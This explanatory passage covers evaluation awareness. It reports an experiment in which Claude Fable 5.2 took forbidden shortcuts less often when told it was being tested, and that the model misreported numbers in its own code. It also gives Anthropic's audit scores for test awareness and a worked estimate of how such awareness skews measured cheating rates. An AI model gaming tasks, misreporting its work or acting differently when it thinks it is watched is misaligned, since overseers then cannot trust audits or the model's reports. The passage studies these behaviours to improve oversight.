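The models in the incidents took real systems for part of a test. A model can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 worked on a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

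In the hacking exercises, believing that nothing was real was associated with more harmful behaviour, whereas here telling the model about a test made it behave better. A capture-the-flag prompt implies that the model will be judged on whether it gets the flag, while a line about measuring behaviour implies that how it gets its result will count.

Fable 5.2 may have changed its behavior to get a good score, as a reward-seeking model would, or it may have taken the line as a request not to cheat. Fable 5.1 barely responded to the same line, so the two models differ, but this comparison can't show whether Fable 5.2 is more calculating or more attentive to what people want. Testing a version of the line that mentions a speed benchmark, for example, would help distinguish these explanations.

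The experiment covers one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", but peralice withdrew that description after a reader's comment. In a wider set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, which suggests it is better at recognising traps than at resisting shortcuts. Some of its cheating was easy to miss. Peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged the model for cheating, and only later noticed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

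Anthropic measures evaluation awareness from the inside. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that an internal sign of treating the situation as a test seems connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the share of transcripts that reached this level:

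| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the 43 percent figure and the cheating test concern the same system.

Anthropic and cheema differ over what the 43 percent means for safety. By Anthropic's definition, awareness of a test shaped a choice in those transcripts. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. A model that notices a test might behave unusually well, in which case an audit would understate the danger. Or it might, like Mythos 5, decide that nothing it does matters, and an audit could then overstate the danger. The score also depends on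 a judge's reading of internal signals, which may accompany a choice without causing it.

The size of the effect matters as much as how common it is. Suppose a model cheats 34 percent of the time when it doesn't think anyone is testing it and 7 percent when it does, and that it recognises 43 percent of its tests. (The figures come from different experiments and serve only as an illustration.) The tests would then show a cheating rate of

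$$0.43 \times 7\% + 0.57 \times 34\% \approx 22\%,$$

when the rate in ordinary use is 34 percent. If recognising a test lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent, as the added line did for Fable 5.1, the tests would show about 55 percent and be nearly right. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude asks for this kind of consistency. It says that a model may point out that it seems to be in a test, but that it would be prudent to act as if the consequences may be real.
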